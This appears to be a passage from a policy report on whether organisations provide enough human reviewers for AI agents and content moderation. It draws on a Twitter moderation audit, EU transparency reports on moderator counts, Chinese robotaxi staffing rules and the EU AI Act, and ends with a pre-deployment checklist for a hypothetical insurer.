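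High prices and scarce experts don't reliably predict a shortage of reviewers. Scarcity can limit how many reviewers are available, but buyers of AI feedback have offered a lawyer $400 an hour, while a platform went without reviewers it could probably have afforded.

The evidence for the platform comes from an audit of Twitter, now X. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, sampled 540,000 tweets posted on 21 September 2022. Trained native speakers labelled those that were hateful under Twitter's own policy. Five months later, only 20.4% of the hateful tweets were gone, and users may have deleted some of those themselves.

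The researchers then simulated a system in which AI ranks tweets by how hateful they look and how much attention they are getting, and people review the highest-ranked first. With the number of moderators Twitter later reported, this would have prevented 24.5% of users' exposure to hate, on average across six languages. Preventing 80% of the exposure in English would have cost about 1.3% of Twitter's global revenue if moderators were paid $20 an hour.

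Tonneau and colleagues regard this as an upper estimate, because they assumed a more laborious review process than platforms probably use. But achieving the same reduction in all eight languages they studied would have cost 7.9% of revenue. The moderator numbers date from autumn 2023, after a change of owner and heavy layoffs, so the simulation doesn't reflect the 2022 team.

A short checking time makes delegation with review cheaper than doing the work by hand, but it doesn't ensure that reviewers will be provided. A manager whose agents are already running can also release their work unreviewed, which takes no reviewer time. The break-even pass rate leaves this option out. Code with good tests is among the easiest work to check, yet review coverage still fell at the software company in He and colleagues' study.

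### When somebody else pays for the error

Whether skipping review saves money depends on what errors cost the organisation that skips it. With 14 employees, each review costs the insurer €6.30, and redoing rejected work adds an average of €0.63. If a tenth of the escalated actions are wrong and reviewers catch 70% of those, 100 reviews cost €693 and stop seven errors. The insurer pays €99 for each error it stops, so it gains from review only if the average error would cost it more than that.

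An insurer loses €500 when an agent overpays a claim by that amount, but saves €500 when the agent wrongly refuses a €500 claim, unless the policyholder complains. If these losses decide staffing, the insurer will keep the people who review payments and gradually lose those who review refusals. The useful predictor would then be the cost of a review compared with the loss the operator itself would bear.

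Twitter's record partly fits this hypothesis. After adjusting for other characteristics, Tonneau and colleagues found that scam tweets were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral ones and adult content 17 points more likely, while the difference for hate speech was close to zero. They note that divisive content often drives engagement, so removing it may cost a platform money. But software may recognise scams more easily, and the study didn't measure how much each kind of content cost the company.

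Fines can make the operator bear the loss. The UK's Online Safety Act allows fines of up to 10% of global revenue. A company interested only in money would gain from spending 1.3% of revenue on English-language review if that reduced its yearly chance of the maximum fine by more than 13 percentage points.

Germany already had a law of this kind, NetzDG, when the tweets appeared. Its maximum fine of €50 million was more than twice the estimated cost of preventing 80% of exposure to hate in German, about $21 million. Yet Twitter removed hateful tweets in German no more often than in languages not covered by such a law. Tonneau and colleagues suggest that this may be because past fines were for reporting and procedural failures, not for failing to remove hate. An operator presumably responds to the fine it expects rather than the maximum, and outsiders can rarely observe what it expects.

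Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, doubt that operators weigh losses this carefully. They claim that engineering budgets, rather than the risk of each deployment, currently determine which AI agents a company monitors. If they are right, even a large loss to the operator would not reliably predict staffing. They give no figures to support this claim, so it is best treated as informed opinion.

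### Output that grows faster than the team

An operator can usually add agents much faster than it can hire people. The insurer could switch on another 50 agents in an afternoon. To keep waits about as short as before, it would then need 15 people at desks instead of 8, and 25 employees instead of 14. The number of employees doesn't quite double, because a larger team copes better with irregular arrivals, but hiring 11 more people could still take months.

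This suggests comparing how fast output can grow with how fast the team can grow. The comparison would have given the right warning at He and colleagues' company, where the number of pull requests grew much faster than the number of reviewers. It also fits the decline in human review for accounts that submit open-source code in bulk.

Security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks, are an older example. As companies moved more of their work online, monitoring software produced more alerts than analysts could read. Srikumar and Nguyen report that analysts now face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss critical ones. If a centre received 3,000 alerts a day and each took 2 minutes to read, it would need more than 12 analysts working eight-hour shifts to read them all.

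The industry responded partly by examining less. It recorded a sample of network traffic, for instance one data packet in 1,000, and concentrated monitoring where the risk was greatest. Srikumar and Nguyen also cite a burnout rate of 71% among analysts, which indicates strain but doesn't measure how many posts were empty or how many alerts nobody read.

Greater use of AI doesn't always lead to less review. In Agarwal and colleagues' data, human review of agent-written pull requests became more common even as developers used agents more. A shortage of reviewers can also arise without a surge in output if the operator cuts its review team, as X and TikTok have done.

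### Work that waits for a reviewer

In some schemes, nothing proceeds until a person decides. A patent application waits for its examiner, and Zoox makes fewer robotaxis available when its remote assistants are too busy. In other schemes, the activity continues while it waits for review. A hateful post stays online until a moderator gets to it, and an attack continues even if the analysts have fallen behind.

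An operator has its own reason to provide reviewers if its agents must stop and wait for approval. If the insurer's agents had to stop at each escalation, a team of seven reviewers would leave them idle about 14% of the time, equivalent to paying for seven agents that do nothing. The manager would see the loss in the daily output and could compare it with the €360 a day that another reviewer costs. If the agents carried on without approval, the same shortage of reviewers would not reduce output.

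A serious difficulty for the hypothesis is that a queue that blocks work also gives the operator a reason to remove the block. Experienced users of Claude Code turn on automatic approval more often than beginners. He and colleagues' company eventually sent some of its pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. It is therefore worth asking before deployment who can switch the block off, and whether that person is also responsible for output.

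A block also does nothing to keep reviews thorough. Patent examiners have to decide every application, however little time they get, and the insurer's reviewers could clear any queue by approving everything.

### Moderator numbers that anyone can look up

Companies might provide more reviewers if outsiders could see a shortfall. The EU's Digital Services Act gives some evidence. It requires the largest platforms to report at least every six months on their content moderation teams, including the teams' qualifications and languages (European Commission, *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*).

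The Star's *Musk's X has a fraction of rivals' content moderators, EU says* (2023) reported that X had 2,294 moderators, TikTok 6,125 and YouTube 16,974. A senior European Commission official hoped the figures would create "peer pressure" on X to catch up.

X cut its content moderation team by almost 20% between one report and the next, and the number of EU languages the team covered fell from 11 to 7, according to the European Commission's *Commission requests information from X on decreasing content moderation resources* (2024). The Commission demanded an explanation and internal documents. A representative of X told Euronews (2024) that automated tools were more effective than human resources.

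A later report from X gives a total of 1,275, 44% below the total in the first report. The table compares the two reports, using figures from the Daily Dot for the earlier language counts.

| Moderators at X, by main language | First report (2023) | Later report |
|---|---|---|
| All languages | 2,294 | 1,275 |
| German | 81 | 69 |
| French | 52 | 67 |
| Spanish | 20 | 15 |
| Italian | 2 | 1 |

Moderators whose main language is English accounted for more than 90% of the reduction, and the number of French speakers rose, but X had only one moderator whose main language was Italian. Europe has many Italian speakers, so a shortage of suitable people is unlikely to explain why X had only one.

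TikTok's moderator count at first rose slightly, from 6,287 in late 2023 to 6,354 in the first half of 2024 (Euronews, 2024). Two years later, Social Media Today reported 3,738 moderators, 64 more than in the previous report but 41% below the 2024 figure. Over roughly the same period, TikTok's monthly users in the EU grew from 150 million to 189 million, so the number of users per moderator rose from about 23,600 to about 50,600.

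The Commission introduced a standard reporting template in July 2025, between those two TikTok figures, so a change in whom the company counts may account for part of the drop. The reports did not prevent large cuts, but with no comparison group, we can't tell whether the cuts would have been even larger without them.

One reason may be that a count of moderators doesn't reveal a shortfall. TikTok removed around 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them automatically. The remaining 6.1 million come to about 13 per moderator per working day. The actual workload is higher, because moderators also handle appeals and watch videos that they leave online. Depending on how many of these there were, 3,738 moderators could be ample or far too few. TikTok can present the cut as progress in automation, and an outsider can't easily disprove it.

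Some gaps did shrink after reports exposed them. In the first half of 2024, TikTok had six moderators for Estonian and eight for Croatian. INACH's *Overview of the latest transparency reports under the DSA*, a comparison by a network of organisations that combat online hate, lists 17 and 29 in TikTok's next report. It still lists none for Maltese or Irish, the two official languages that previously had no dedicated moderators. A missing language is easier to criticise than a low total, because zero is obviously too few. But TikTok may have had other reasons for adding Estonian and Croatian moderators, or may have classified existing staff differently.

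The language figures also allow a rough check on whether workload predicts staffing, that is, whether languages with more content have more moderators. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compared moderator numbers with independent estimates of content in each language. On X, Italian and Bulgarian had similar numbers of moderators, although Italian had 78 times as much content. Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic had only 7% to 9% as many moderators per unit of content as English. On YouTube, most EU languages had more moderators per unit of content than English.

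The volume of content was therefore a poor guide to staffing at X in particular. The comparison is imperfect, because languages differ in how much of their content breaks the rules, and bilingual moderators can help in a second language. German had more moderators than English relative to its content on X. Germany's law may have led the company to employ more moderators without leading it to remove more hate, although the moderator counts are from a later period than the tweets in Tonneau and colleagues' audit.

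*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the first transparency reports in the standard format from eight platforms and found problems with consistency and completeness in all of them. YouTube, for example, reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents, so a ratio of users to moderators for that country would be meaningless. Some headcounts also cover work outside the EU. X states that its moderators are not reserved for EU matters, and INACH notes that Meta's large Spanish and Portuguese teams also serve other parts of the world.

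### China's ratio for driverless taxis

A law can avoid arguments about adequate staffing by setting a minimum number of staff. The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) require at least one remote safety officer for every three fully autonomous taxis, and allow remote supervision only in designated areas with the city's approval. A self-driving bus needs a driver or safety officer on board. Before starting, operators must submit a safety plan that includes their staffing.

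At a ratio of one person to three vehicles, a fleet the size of Waymo's, 3,000 vehicles, would need 1,000 people on duty, but Waymo has about 70. The two jobs differ, since a Chinese safety officer must be able to take control of the vehicle.

Human Progress, reposting an article from The AV Market Strategist, reports that China has since loosened the requirement, though the repost doesn't cite a new rule. By early 2025, the Chinese robotaxi company Pony.ai had reached one remote operator for every 20 vehicles, and it was aiming for one for every 30 by the end of that year. The 2023 guidelines let local authorities set stricter standards than the ministry's but contain nothing that allows weaker ones. A ratio of one to 20 would therefore have broken the guidelines unless the ministry had relaxed them or the company was counting something different.

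Such a rule comes under pressure because relaxing it saves so many jobs' worth of staffing. For 3,000 vehicles, moving from 3 vehicles per person to 20 removes 850 posts, or about 3,570 full-time jobs if the fleet runs around the clock. According to the same article, the original ratio reflected worries about taxi drivers losing their jobs as well as about safety, which makes it harder to defend once the vehicles seldom need help.

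A legal minimum probably decides staffing while it is in force, although no independent count shows how many operators complied. A forecast also depends on who can lower the minimum and what evidence they would need. The minimum has to be based on something the operator can't easily redefine. If the rule were one reviewer per three agents, the insurer would need 17 people on duty for its 50 agents, but 50 people if it split each agent into three.

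### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

The EU AI Act does not specify how many people must oversee a high-risk system, a category that includes AI for recruitment and credit decisions. Article 14 mainly concerns developers, who must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. This includes being able to understand its limits, avoid trusting it too much, overrule it and stop it. Under Article 26, organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but can organise their own resources as they choose.

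The list in Article 26 doesn't mention time. Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy*, which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents, recommends that organisations assign oversight only to people who also have the time to do it. A regulator could argue that "support" includes enough time, but an inspector would have no figure to check. If Article 26 applied to the insurer, the insurer could appoint five well-trained reviewers with authority to stop any payment, and an inspector using the list would not discover that the work needs 14.

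The Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database). Under Article 14, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. If a system produced 200 matches a day and each reviewer took 3 minutes per match, having two reviewers check every match would take 20 hours a day, compared with 10 hours for one reviewer.

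This rule sets a number of people per decision and blocks the action until they have decided. If there were too few reviewers, matches would wait, because nobody could lawfully act on an unchecked one. If coverage depends on such a block, it should be better here than under Article 26 alone. The rule does not protect depth, because two people can each confirm a match in two seconds. It also exempts law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers the two-person check disproportionate, and those are some of the most likely uses.

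Nobody can compare these expectations with practice yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The delay gives researchers time to record organisations' oversight plans before the duties apply, so that they can compare those plans with actual staffing a year afterwards.

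### A checklist before deployment

Until somebody runs that test, a designer or regulator can only ask questions that the cases suggest. The table lists these questions with answers for the hypothetical insurer, and the last column shows how much each question rests on evidence and how much on argument.

| Question | The insurer's answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Does the budget cover every review at the required depth, including waits and absences? | 14 employees, or 18 if reviewers become careless after 60 reviews a day | Arithmetic, plus evidence from patent examiners that less time means less searching |
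| How fast can output grow, and how fast can the team? | 50 more agents in an afternoon; 11 more employees in several months | Evidence from code review, with counterexamples |
| Does the action wait for a reviewer, and who can switch that off? | Escalated actions wait; only the compliance department can change the rule | Mostly argument, with a few supporting cases |
| Who pays for a missed error? | The insurer for overpayments; policyholders for wrong refusals | Argument; the Twitter audit fits only in part |
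| What can outsiders see besides the number of reviewers? | The age of the queue, reviews per hour and the catch rate for planted errors | Evidence that headcounts alone did not prevent cuts; argument that these figures would work better |
| Does a law or contract set a minimum, and who can lower it? | No | Argument, plus one Chinese rule that operators appear to have outgrown |
| Do reviewers have the time, training, authority and expertise to say no? | Yes for ordinary claims; not yet for the fifth that need a specialist | Argument, plus fieldwork in one laboratory |
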